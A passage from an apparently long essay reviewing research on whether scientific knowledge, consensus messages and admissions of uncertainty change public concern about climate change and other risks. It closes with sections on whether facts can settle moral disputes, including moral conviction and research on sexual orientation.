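This leaves the gap in the 2012 survey unexplained, but there are other possible explanations. Numerate people may follow the news more, and so hear more from their own side's politicians. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* describes research on Covid-19 in which American partisans who reasoned better were also further apart on several questions. When the researchers controlled for which media people trusted, the pattern disappeared for false beliefs, intentions to get vaccinated and precautions, but remained for how risky people thought the disease was. Media trust is a debatable control, though, since people may choose their media to protect their identity.

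It is also unclear how many topics the theory applies to. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* criticises it for relying on a small number of issues, and reports very little evidence that people who reason better are more hostile to science in general. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* found a similar widening of the divide on immigration, but notes that something other than motivated reasoning may explain it.

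Kahan and colleagues also asked the same people about nuclear power, and those with higher scores were much less worried about it. The coefficient was −0.30, more than three times as large as for climate change, and it barely changed when the researchers controlled for worldview. This fits Fremlin's view that ignorance made people too anxious about energy supplies.

The gap between the two groups also widened for nuclear power, which Kahan and colleagues count in favour of their theory. But their coefficients imply that worry fell as scores rose in both groups, by about 1.1 points per standard deviation among strong hierarchical individualists and 0.6 among strong egalitarian communitarians. Egalitarians tend to be suspicious of industry, so on their theory the more skilful reasoners among them should have found better reasons to fear nuclear power. They were less afraid of it than other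 egalitarians, though their identity may have made the fall in worry smaller.

### Feeling informed and being informed

A self-rating measures confidence as well as knowledge. Someone who had read a dozen articles in 2004 blaming global warming on the sun could have rated himself 9 out of 10, while a student of atmospheric physics who was aware of the gaps in her knowledge might have chosen 6. Researchers now mostly test people's knowledge instead. Lubej, Petraš and Kirbiš (2025), in *Measuring climate knowledge*, reviewed 92 studies and found that only a minority used self-ratings.

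Hornsey and colleagues found that belief in climate change correlated positively with both kinds of knowledge, but more strongly with tested knowledge (0.253 across 17 studies) than with self-rated knowledge (0.182 across 33). Self-rated knowledge was more closely tied to belief outside the United States, as one would expect if American party politics weakens the connection.

Results vary widely around these averages. Given the spread that Hornsey and colleagues report between studies of tested knowledge, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.55. The studies also measured belief that climate change is real, or that humans cause it, rather than worry about it.

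There is less evidence on worry itself, but it mostly agrees. Kühner and Zacher cite work in which people who scored higher on knowledge tests saw more risk, while people who rated their own knowledge higher did not. One of these papers is a 2014 comparison by Stoutenborough and Vedlitz; Vedlitz also co-authored the 2008 study. A New Zealand thesis, *Does Knowledge about Climate Change Predict Concern?*, had the same result. Among 269 randomly selected people, those who thought they knew a lot were not especially concerned. In a second group of 452, those who actually knew a lot were especially concerned, but this group was recruited through personal contacts, so the two samples may have differed in other ways.

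The link between knowledge and worry is weak even when researchers use proper tests, as in Kühner and Zacher's German survey. On one of their two tests, people got more than four of the five questions right on average, which makes it hard to tell the well informed from the rest. Kühner and Zacher also cite a meta-analysis of nine studies that found no overall link between knowledge and climate anxiety.

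In June 2026, Theodorou, Milani and colleagues pooled research on floods, earthquakes, climate change and similar dangers in *The antecedents of risk perception in the context of natural hazards*. They sorted the possible influences on perceived risk into three clusters. The cluster that includes knowledge had the most medium and large effects, but it also includes people's past experience of the hazard, so this is only indirect evidence that knowledge affects perceived risk.

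Education is a cruder measure of knowledge, but it is available for far more countries. *Global Public Concerns about Climate Change* used a 2021 poll from 121 countries and found that more education predicted more concern. In the American polls that McCright and Dunlap analysed, however, more education went with slightly less worry on one question and made no difference on another.

### Which facts people know

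Joseph Arvai, one of the researchers who reopened the question after 2012, told The University Record that what earlier studies measured "had little to do with climate change" and mostly reflected how much basic science people knew. His objection applies to the American survey, where people could answer every question correctly without knowing anything about the climate. For example, someone might know that electrons are smaller than atoms but not how two degrees of warming would affect harvests.

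Shi, Visschers and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge as a driver of public perceptions about climate change reassessed*, distinguished physical knowledge, such as how carbon dioxide is produced, from knowledge of the human causes of climate change and knowledge of its predicted consequences. They surveyed 2,495 people in the United States, Canada, China, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Physics Today's *Different kinds of knowledge tied to concern about climate change* (2016).

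People who knew more about the causes or the consequences of climate change were more concerned, but Shi and colleagues found that physical knowledge was linked to less concern or made no difference. In *What makes us care about climate change?*, a press release on the study, Arvai suggests that technical detail draws attention away from the people and animals at risk. That is a guess, and simpler explanations may fit the finding just as well. Knowing how carbon dioxide forms doesn't help anyone judge how many people a heatwave will kill, so it gives them no reason to worry. Physical knowledge might also be more common among people with technical jobs, who may be calmer about environmental risks for other reasons.

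The positive results also have a weakness, because some test questions measure agreement as much as knowledge. Someone who has read the IPCC's reports and rejects them will answer that humans are not the main cause of warming, and the test will count that as ignorance. That person is also unlikely to be worried, so a few people like this would produce a link between knowledge and concern even if learning the facts had no effect on anyone. *Belief-neutral Versus Belief-linked Knowledge as Predictors of Climate-change Opinions* used American surveys from 2016 and 2021 to separate these belief-linked questions from belief-neutral ones, which a sceptic could answer correctly without contradicting their own views. Belief-neutral knowledge was the weaker predictor of belief in climate change, and trust in science was a stronger predictor than either kind of knowledge.

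Other research using questions that sceptics can answer correctly has also found modest effects. Pew Research Center measured Americans' science knowledge with a nine-question test and found that it had small and inconsistent effects on their views about the climate, and only among Democrats, not Republicans. A sceptic who learns what climate scientists have found still has to decide whether to believe them, and a knowledge test doesn't measure that decision.

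## What happens when people are told how sure scientists are?

Surveys show that people who know more about climate change tend to worry slightly more about it, but many other differences between people could explain the link. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads a message about how sure scientists are. Some messages stress agreement, for example by stating that 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate. Others stress uncertainty by mentioning a finding's error range, a gap in the evidence or a dissenting expert. If certainty itself calms people, messages that stress agreement should lower concern about climate change, and messages that stress uncertainty should raise it.

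### The gateway belief model

Many experiments on scientific agreement draw on the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues set out in 2015. The model starts from the observation that people underestimate how much scientists agree. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) describes correcting this mistake as a gateway to smaller changes in people's beliefs and feelings, which together predict their support for public action.

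Tom, a hypothetical electrician, thinks that about 70% of climate scientists blame humans for global warming. He reads on a poster that the true figure is 97% and raises his estimate, known as his perceived consensus, to 90%. Because he mostly trusts scientists, he becomes a little more convinced that the climate is changing and that humans are the main cause. He then worries about it a little more. His new beliefs and his worry make him slightly more supportive of government action.

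The effect should shrink at each step, because Tom's worry also depends on his job, his friends and last summer's weather. Suppose the poster raises perceived consensus by 0.5 standard deviations. Suppose also that belief rises by 0.3 for each unit of perceived consensus, worry by 0.5 for each unit of belief, and support by 0.5 for each unit of worry. Along this path, the poster's effect on support is:

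0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04

So even if the model is right, a single message may change support by an amount that most experiments are too small to detect.

### A test in 27 countries

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* randomly assigned 10,527 people to three groups. The first group read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second read the same statement and also that 88 percent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The control group read neither statement. The table compares the first group with the control group.

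| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

If we randomly pick someone who read the message and someone from the control group, the reader will give the higher estimate of scientific agreement about 63 percent of the time, but will be the more worried of the two only about 51 percent of the time.

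The intervals for worry and support both include zero. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results for worry were about five times as likely if the message raises worry as if it has no effect. The results for support were about 1.6 times as likely if the message has no effect, which barely favors either hypothesis.

The message therefore probably made people very slightly more worried. It is very unlikely to have reduced their worry meaningfully, since the lower end of the interval for worry is −0.01. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that hearing about scientific certainty lowers concern, at least for one message about the existence and cause of climate change.

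The message had little room to raise estimates, though, because participants already put the consensus at about 85 percent on average. The researchers recruited them through social media, and 68 percent had a university degree. A sample with more doubters might have shown larger effects. People on the political right and people with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, because they started further from the truth. Among people who started from the same estimate, however, those on the left corrected it more than those on the right. Being on the right seems to have weakened people's response to the message somewhat without reversing it.

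Adding that 88 percent of scientists see a crisis did not raise worry or support any further, even though it mentions the danger that the 97 percent message leaves out. Participants had already guessed that about 84 percent of scientists saw a crisis, so they learned little. The researchers also suggest that 88 percent may sound like a noticeable amount of dissent.

### Agreement can also reassure

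The results for belief match earlier research. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. One exposure to a message about scientific agreement raised perceived consensus by a Hedges' *g* of 0.55 (a version of *d* adjusted for small samples) and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. The meta-analysis did not cover worry or support for policy. Thirty-three of the experiments were about climate change and only two about vaccination, so it provides little evidence about vaccines.

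The effects were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but scientists agree that climate change is dangerous and that approved genetically modified food is safe to eat. Believing them should therefore raise concern about the climate and lower concern about the food. *When experts matter*, a set of experiments with 5,087 people in Spain, found that messages about scientific agreement made people more likely to believe that genetically modified organisms are safe and less likely to support a ban. Certainty reduced support for precautions in these experiments, but only because the scientists were certain that there was little to fear. None of the messages changed beliefs about vaccines.

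### Does the effect reach support for policy?

The 27-country study found no clear effect on support, but it didn't test the gateway model's chain of steps, because the researchers had not measured all the beliefs beforehand. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* examined the whole chain, using nine studies with 12,975 participants. It found that messages about scientific agreement raised belief, worry and support for public action.

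The two results conflict less than they seem to. Researchers would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of directly detecting an effect of 0.04 on support, and the 27-country test had about 3,500. An effect of 0.04 is also well within that test's interval of −0.03 to 0.08. The meta-analysis could detect a smaller effect because it estimated the separate links in the chain, most of which are stronger than the overall effect.

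The experimenters randomly assigned the message, but not belief or worry. A farmer who lost a harvest to drought may worry more and also want the government to act, even if her worry has no influence on her politics. The links between belief, worry and support therefore rest partly on correlation, and a good statistical fit can't rule out other explanations. There is strong evidence that the message affects perceived consensus, but the evidence that it affects support depends on assumptions about those links. Expressing support in a questionnaire also requires no sacrifice, so even a clear effect on support wouldn't show that people are willing to act.

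The main objection to the model is that messages about consensus may provoke reactance, the urge to push back when you feel that someone is telling you what to think. Rode et al. (2022) describe a 2019 study by Ma and colleagues in which the consensus message lowered policy support through reactance. But the message could also affect support in other ways. If reactance lowers support by 0.03 and stronger belief raises it by 0.07, for example, the message still raises support by 0.04 overall. Ma and colleagues had not established this overall effect. In a 2021 reply to Chinn and Hart, two other critics, van der Linden and colleagues argued that the importance of reactance depends on how the message ultimately affects people's attitudes.

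The reply is sound, but it leaves open whether the message backfires among people who are especially prone to reactance. Rode and colleagues looked for this effect in a meta-analysis of attempts to change climate attitudes. They thought conservatives might resist messages about consensus, but found little evidence that these messages backfire.

Gustafson and Rice report one experiment that did find a backlash. In 2014, Aklin and Urpelainen varied the share of experts who agreed on an environmental policy, using figures such as 60, 80 and 98 percent. Greater agreement raised support for the policy among people who trusted scientists, but lowered it among people who didn't. Gustafson and Rice suggest that near unanimity may have confirmed suspicions that scientists were colluding. The backlash may also have arisen because Aklin and Urpelainen's message concerned what the government should do,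 whereas the 97 percent message concerns what is happening to the climate. It is easier to defer to scientists about the atmosphere than about how business should be regulated.

Kahan has raised a different doubt, about whether laboratory results carry over to a world where people hear competing messages and have loyalties to protect. The effect on perceived consensus lasts for days or weeks in some experiments, and a message about the consensus can neutralise counterarguments. But outside the laboratory, opponents of climate policy can keep replying. In 2018, fewer Republicans than in 2017 thought that most scientists believed in global warming, although campaigners had been publicising the 97 percent figure for years.

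### What happens when scientists admit uncertainty

In experiments on uncertainty, researchers instead add a reason for doubt to the version of a scientific claim that some participants read. In their 2020 review, Gustafson and Rice collected 68 such experiments from 48 publications, with nearly 39,000 participants. They counted an effect as positive if people believed the message more, trusted it more or became more willing to follow its advice.

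Most of the negative effects came from consensus uncertainty, or disagreement among experts. Gustafson and Rice found no positive main effect from it. They found only positive or null effects from technical uncertainty, such as an error range. Admitting a gap in knowledge had mixed effects.

Their table has a few exceptions. In a 1995 study by Johnson and Slovic, giving a range for a chemical hazard made people trust the source more but see it as less expert. In a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields, people who read about disagreement rated the state of scientific knowledge more highly. These exceptions don't overturn the pattern, but they do make "never" too strong. Counting significant results also gives an experiment with 78 students as much weight as one with 2,700 adults.

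Guo and colleagues instead pooled effect sizes from 43 articles. The starred figures below are close enough to zero that they could be due to chance.

| Effect of admitting uncertainty on (*d*) | Epistemic | Consensus | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Credibility | 0.09 | −0.08* | −0.06* |
| Attitudes | −0.05* | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Intentions to act | −0.07* | −0.12* | 0.04* |

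Admitting a gap in the evidence made the message slightly more credible, perhaps because the admission seemed honest. Disagreement among experts had no clear effect on credibility, but it made attitudes towards the subject of the message slightly less favourable. "Attitudes" includes beliefs, because there were too few studies to analyse the two separately.

The figure of −0.15 for technical uncertainty seems to contradict Gustafson and Rice, who found no negative effects, but it comes from only three studies, so it is weak evidence that ranges and probabilities harm attitudes. Consensus uncertainty had an estimated effect of −0.12 on both attitudes and intentions. The effect only just passed the usual test of statistical significance for attitudes and only just failed it for intentions, so these results don't show that disagreement among experts changes what people think without changing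 what they plan to do.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, focused on trust in the person or organisation behind the message. They found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on this trust across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. The conclusion was the same when they kept only the seven studies without major design flaws.

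One flaw they found affects how to interpret the whole field. Some control groups read that a finding was certain, while others read the finding without any mention of uncertainty. People may assume some doubt when they read a bare claim, so adding a sentence about uncertainty may change little. Comparing that sentence with an emphatic assurance could give a different answer, and would better test whether certainty affects concern. Most of the studies also used invented communicators, and people may react differently to a health minister they already dislike.

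### Does uncertainty alarm people or calm them?

Trust is a poor measure of concern. Someone who trusts a scientist more for admitting what she doesn't know can worry more because of that uncertainty, or worry less because the danger might not be real. Neither meta-analysis on uncertainty gives a separate result for worry.

Some of the experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review did measure worry or perceived risk, but their results conflicted. People saw more risk when Johnson and Slovic gave them a range for a chemical hazard. In a 2011 experiment by Han and colleagues, technical uncertainty about cancer risk made people more worried but did not change how large they thought the risk was. In 2001, Lipkus and colleagues found that technical uncertainty lowered perceived cancer risk, but their message was meant to reassure. Kortenkamp and Basten found that disagreement among scientists lowered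 perceived risk in small student samples.

A range may alarm people because it draws attention to its upper end. If scientists predict that the sea will rise by between 7 and 15 centimetres, rather than by 11, a homeowner may think about 15. But if she hears that one expert expects a flood and another doesn't, she has a reason to dismiss the danger. This would explain why error ranges sometimes raise concern and expert disagreement sometimes lowers it, but the studies are too few and too different to establish this explanation.

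Many effects on concern may also be close to zero. Gustafson and Rice's 2019 experiment presented 2,214 people with four kinds of uncertainty about three scientific topics. Three of the four had no significant effect on beliefs, perceived risk or intentions. The fourth, consensus uncertainty, had some negative effects on beliefs and credibility, but only for climate change. On this evidence, greater certainty would often have no effect, but it could raise or lower concern slightly depending on which kind of uncertainty it removes.

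### Whose trust rises and whose falls

An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues expected admissions of uncertainty to lower trust when the evidence fits what people already believe and raise it when the evidence contradicts their beliefs.

In one of their two experiments, 1,001 Americans first rated whether extreme weather had become more common in the United States since 1900. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read either that hurricanes had become more frequent or that they had not, so people at both ends of the range of opinion could receive welcome or unwelcome evidence. Half of the statements included a reason for uncertainty.

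When the statement contained no uncertainty, people trusted evidence much more if it fit their beliefs. Trust in the information rose by about 0.50 standard deviations for each standard deviation of fit. Adding uncertainty reduced this increase by 0.40, to 0.10. It raised trust among people who disliked the evidence and lowered it among people who liked it. Trust in the source changed in the same way. The other experiment, with about 600 people, concerned a possible link between Covid-19 vaccines and facial paralysis. Uncertainty weakened the connection between fit and trust there too, from 0.58 to 0.24.

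Doubts about the evidence brought the two camps closer together, the opposite of what you might expect from identity-protective reasoning. Dries and colleagues found no sign that uncertainty polarised trust or belief.

However, people who thought extreme weather had increased trusted the statement about more frequent hurricanes less when it included uncertainty. They still accepted the doubts it raised, becoming less convinced that hurricanes had become more frequent. A climate scientist who admits uncertainty might therefore gain trust among doubters and lose some among supporters, while making both groups slightly less sure of the finding. Neither experiment measured worry or support for policy, so it is unclear whether admitting uncertainty would change what people want the government to do.

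van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, had earlier found that prior beliefs did not affect how people responded to uncertainty. They ran four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, on topics that included climate change and immigration. Dries and colleagues suggest that the claims in those experiments were not controversial enough to provoke opposite reactions. That is plausible, because prior beliefs mostly had only small effects on trust there in the first place. But it also means that the reversal may occur only with claims that people strongly want to accept or reject.

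Other differences between readers probably matter. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough*, asked Americans to read journalism that presented brain imaging as either full of uncertainty or close to a breakthrough. They suggest that knowledgeable readers' trust may depend on whether scientists express as much uncertainty as those readers can tolerate. Gustafson and Rice describe a similar result for climate change, where people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty than those who thought it should uncover absolute truths.

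### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

The same amount of uncertainty can have different effects depending on how it is worded. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, a study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries compared ways of expressing uncertainty about Covid-19 statistics. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the statistics but not in their source. Saying only that a number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

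People may also treat evidence of uncertain quality as if it were bad. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, participants who read that the quality of some public health evidence was uncertain responded much as they did to evidence of low quality. They trusted the information less and used it less in their decisions. Explaining why the quality was uncertain didn't help.

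The IPCC's vocabulary may have a similar problem. The panel uses "unlikely" for outcomes with a probability below 33 percent. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared this word with "a small probability" and similar phrases in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first experiment, participants took all the phrases to mean a chance of roughly 15 to 19 percent. But "unlikely" made people think about why the event might not happen, while "a small possibility" mostly made them think about why it might.

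The word "unlikely" also suggested disagreement. Participants imagined a climate scientist at a televised discussion who called a temperature rise of 3 degrees "unlikely". Fifty-three percent thought the scientist disagreed with the others, and 15 percent thought the scientist agreed. When the scientist instead said there was "a small possibility" of such a rise, those figures were 22 and 34 percent. This makes sense because in ordinary conversation people often say "that's unlikely" to someone who has just claimed the opposite.

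The setting may have encouraged people to imagine an argument, so the researchers later attributed the forecast to the IPCC itself. They gave each of 802 British adults one of four statements and asked them how many of 100 scientists would agree with it and how concerned it made them, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Statement about warming of 3°C | Scientists who would agree | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach this level | 42 | 2.64 |
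| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 2.70 |

People who read "a small probability" instead of "unlikely" thought, on average, that 17 more scientists agreed, a *d* of about 0.6. This effect was larger than that of the 97 percent message in the 27-country test, although the questions were different. Concern hardly changed, and the differences among the four groups were small enough to be due to chance.

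In the previous experiment, the wording changed perceived consensus but not concern. In the next, with 873 people, "unlikely" did produce less concern than "a small probability", even for forecasts of winter rainfall, where the wording made no clear difference to perceived consensus. People were therefore probably less concerned about the rainfall forecasts for some reason other than a belief that scientists disagreed. The simpler explanation is that "unlikely" drew their attention to the possibility that nothing would happen.

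These experiments did not measure support for climate policy. Juanchich and colleagues cite earlier research on a computer game in which players decided whether to leave an area threatened by a landslide. Players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" were less ready to evacuate than those who read that there was "a small probability" of one. Describing the same probability in different words may therefore affect whether people protect themselves, at least when making an immediate decision in a game.

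Juanchich and colleagues recommend using "a small probability" for outcomes that people should take seriously and keeping "unlikely" for claims they can safely disregard, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. The recommendation is reasonable, but a writer who follows it is judging what deserves attention as well as stating the odds.

### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

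Most of these experiments end soon after participants read a single message, so they miss a possible drawback of sounding certain that appears only if the claim later proves false.

In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner report five survey experiments on trust in science and support for policies based on it. They surveyed more than 6,000 Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic, when forecasts of deaths and infections kept changing. Emphasising the uncertainty of projections lowered trust in some situations. Downplaying it could raise support in the short term, but later reversals could reduce that gain or even damage trust in science. Criticism of the science did more harm when it came from Democratic politicians than from Republicans, perhaps because people expected Democrats to defend scientists.

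Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, measured trust before and after participants read that a vaccine was less effective than announced. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new Covid-19 vaccine. In one version, the official confirmed that the vaccine was 60 percent effective. In the other, the official said it was between 50 and 70 percent effective and explained that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. All participants then read that, according to the most reliable research, the figure was nearer 40 percent.

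At first, people who read the confident announcement and people who read the cautious one reported the same trust and the same willingness to get vaccinated. After the bad news, both measures fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had read the confident announcement (*d* = 0.34 for each difference). The cautious official kept more trust even though 40 percent was below the range of 50 to 70 percent.

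The confident official also promised that the vaccine would allow the government to lift restrictions, whereas the cautious one said only that it might. Participants may have lost trust because of the broken promise as well as the precise number. The "later" news arrived within the same questionnaire, so the experiment can't show how long the loss of trust would last. Gretton and Mastroianni argue that researchers should examine long-term responses to uncertainty as well as immediate ones.

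In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested a more complete reversal with 800 participants. A fictional health authority announced that a new Covid-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, then later reported data that showed a link. Trust fell less when the authority had initially admitted uncertainty. Giving a reason for the uncertainty, such as incomplete data on patients, did not seem to harm trust.

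Scientists therefore risk more by sounding certain when a claim is more likely to change. The IPCC has risked little by stating confidently that humans are warming the planet, because the evidence has kept getting stronger. It risked more with its forecast for the Atlantic currents, which it later became less sure about.

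## Can scientific findings settle a moral dispute?

In the experiments on scientific agreement, people changed their beliefs about the climate much more than their views on what governments should do. This is partly what we should expect, because a view about what to do also depends on values. Here is a short moral argument:

1. It is wrong to cause an animal serious pain just to save a few minutes.
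2. Boiling a lobster alive causes it serious pain, and killing it quickly first takes only a few minutes.
3. So it is wrong to boil a lobster alive.

The first premise is moral and the second is factual. The argument would fail if researchers discovered that lobsters feel nothing, or if killing the lobster before cooking it took a trained person an hour. But no discovery about lobster nerves will persuade a cook who thinks an animal's pain doesn't matter, because he can accept all of the second premise and still reject the conclusion.

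Some words are partly factual and partly moral. A physiologist can measure how long a lobster struggles in the pot, but calling its pain "serious" is partly a moral judgement. To find out what kind of dispute two people are having, we can ask whether they would still disagree if they agreed on all the facts. If they would, more research can't settle it.

### Why more research can prolong a dispute

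Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argued that research often intensifies such disputes, even when everyone involved is honest and competent. Nature is so complicated that scientists can find sound facts to support many different positions, and people pick the facts that bear on what they care about. He called this an "excess of objectivity". For example, someone who wants to cut emissions could cite climate models suggesting that warming will make extreme weather worse. Someone who would rather spend the money on flood defences could cite research attributing rising storm losses to where people build. Both could be right, so proving one right would not refute the other.

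Sarewitz thinks scientists' fields also incline them towards certain values. Oceanographers once planned to measure global warming by sending sound across the ocean, and biologists objected that the noise might hurt whales. An official review could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their objections.

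More research can also increase uncertainty. For over a decade, scientists estimated that water seeped through the rock at Yucca Mountain, a planned nuclear waste site in Nevada, at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. Then samples from a new tunnel showed traces of Cold War bomb tests, which suggested that water had sunk 300 metres in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the rate at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Sarewitz counts this as research failing to reduce uncertainty, but I think the wider range was an improvement because the old one was probably too low, and a confident mistake about where water will carry nuclear waste is worse than uncertainty.

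Sarewitz contrasts these disputes with the American presidential election of 2000, which depended on a single whole number, the difference between two vote totals in Florida. Statisticians could have argued for years about the more than 175,000 ballots that the machines had rejected. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure. He wants environmental disputes to work more like this, with people arguing openly about values before they ask scientists for help. He suggests a "quiet period" during which anyone making a scientific claim in public would have to state their values and interests.

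His best example of hidden values is genetically modified food. In many European countries, most people told pollsters that they wouldn't buy it even if it were safe, cheaper and good for the environment. Their worries included the power of large companies and the future of European farming. But World Trade Organization rules allow countries to restrict such food only on scientific grounds, so opponents had to argue about safety. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly describes science as a poor stand-in for political and philosophical debates.

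### When facts narrow a dispute

Sarewitz mostly chose long-running disputes, where research is least likely to have produced agreement. People soon forget the disputes that a good study ended. Governments also fund research on subjects that people are already fighting about, so a lot of research will accompany a lot of controversy even if the research reduces the controversy a little. The same problem affects *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), which points out that the American climate dispute was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government-funded research. Cues from politicians explain that bitterness better than the research does.

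Also, the two sides do not always continue to have sound facts to cite. In 2004, Sarewitz could still point to satellite and balloon data that showed less warming in the atmosphere than at the surface, which gave sceptics a respectable argument. He thought that resolving the discrepancy "would not really solve anything". Two years later, an American government review concluded that errors in the data had caused the discrepancy. Sceptics thus lost one of their best arguments, though they had plenty of others.

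In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no sign that unwelcome evidence makes people hold their views more strongly, even in conditions that should have favoured this effect. Such an effect would have strengthened Sarewitz's argument.

Facts have also changed policy on questions that people consider deeply moral. In January 2000, George Ryan, the governor of Illinois and a supporter of the death penalty, suspended executions there. Since 1977 the state had executed 12 people and released 13 from death row after their convictions were overturned. Although these numbers have no bearing on whether murderers deserve to die, they mattered because almost everybody on both sides already agreed that the state shouldn't kill innocent people.

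The agreement to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is similar, since nobody wanted more skin cancer. Sarewitz calls it the most obvious candidate for a success of science, but says it also depended on willing diplomats and on substitutes from the chemical company DuPont. That is a fair point, but the science could still have mattered. Research seems most likely to narrow a dispute when the two sides share a moral premise and the facts show that it applies.

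### Moral conviction

Some people hold a moral view so firmly that they may not care which facts others use to support or attack it. Psychologists call such a view a moral conviction, and *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research on it. Researchers usually measure moral conviction by asking people, typically on a scale from 1 to 5, how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions".

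A moral conviction differs from a strong opinion. Suppose two neighbours are equally opposed to a new runway. One can't stand the noise over her garden, while the other thinks it is wrong to add to emissions that will harm people elsewhere. Only the second has a moral conviction. The researchers let people decide for themselves which issues are moral, because two people can see the same issue differently. For instance, some people oppose abortion because their church does, but don't feel they would have reached this view themselves.

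People tend to see their moral convictions as facts. Across 21 issues, people with a stronger moral conviction about an issue were more likely to consider their position objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and valid in every time and place (0.44). This could make evidence seem unnecessary, just as nobody needs a study to know that torturing children is wrong.

People with strong moral convictions also defer less to authority. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 2006 on a case about doctors helping patients to die, people's views of how fair the decision was depended mainly on their moral conviction about the issue, and much less on how legitimate they had considered the court beforehand. In one experiment, people read about a legal decision and then filled in a questionnaire with a borrowed pen. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions.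 People with strong moral convictions are also less swayed by hearing what the majority thinks.

These studies are about courts, laws and majorities, so they don't show that people with strong moral convictions would also ignore scientists. Someone could reject a court's ruling on whether assisted dying is allowed and still believe a doctor's estimate of how long a patient will live. A proper test would give people scientific evidence for and against the factual premise of their own view, and check whether those with stronger moral convictions update their beliefs less than others whose opinions are equally strong. Until someone does this, the claim that moral conviction makes people discount scientific evidence is plausible but unproven.

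People with stronger moral convictions tend to be more willing to act. Skitka and colleagues cite an analysis of data from 39,085 people, in which those with stronger moral convictions about a cause or candidate were more likely to vote or campaign, whether they were on the left or the right. In three studies of disputes at universities, a feeling of obligation explained this link, while people's belief that their action would make a difference did not. So some people will act for a cause even if they doubt that they can help it, and better evidence that action works may not be enough to make people act.

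Facts about harm do not seem to be the main thing that turns an issue into a moral one. In the studies that followed people over time and in experiments, strong emotions predicted a rise in moral conviction more reliably than beliefs about harm did.

### Research on the causes of sexual orientation

Gay rights campaigners have often argued that people are born gay. Stein, in *Immutability and Innateness Arguments About Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Rights*, separates this argument into a scientific claim, that people do not choose their sexual orientation, and an ethical one, that nobody should be punished for what they didn't choose. If the scientific claim were false, this argument would fail, but it wouldn't follow that gay people deserve punishment. Many countries protect religious freedom even though people choose their religion.

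The research bears less directly on choice than both sides often assume. The Scientist's *To Study Unfettered* points out that the alternative to a genetic cause is an environmental one, which people may not have chosen either. For example, a child in Lisbon learns Portuguese from the people around her without choosing it as her first language.

In surveys, people who think sexual orientation is inborn are more supportive of gay rights. Political scientists Don Haider-Markel and Mark Joslyn think the belief causes the support. They concluded that genetic explanations had probably made same-sex marriage more acceptable over the previous decade, according to the University of Kansas' *Better understanding genetics can reduce stereotypical behavior, KU study finds* (2016). Joslyn argued that people find homosexuality less morally troubling if they think it cannot be changed.

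But biological explanations do not always make people more tolerant. Haider-Markel and Joslyn compared how many Americans believed that Black people have an inborn disability in learning with how many wanted a law against interracial marriage. The two percentages had a correlation of 0.96 over the years. Any two attitudes that decline together over several decades will be strongly correlated, so this doesn't show that one caused the other, but it does show that people can use the idea of inborn difference to justify discrimination as well as to oppose it.

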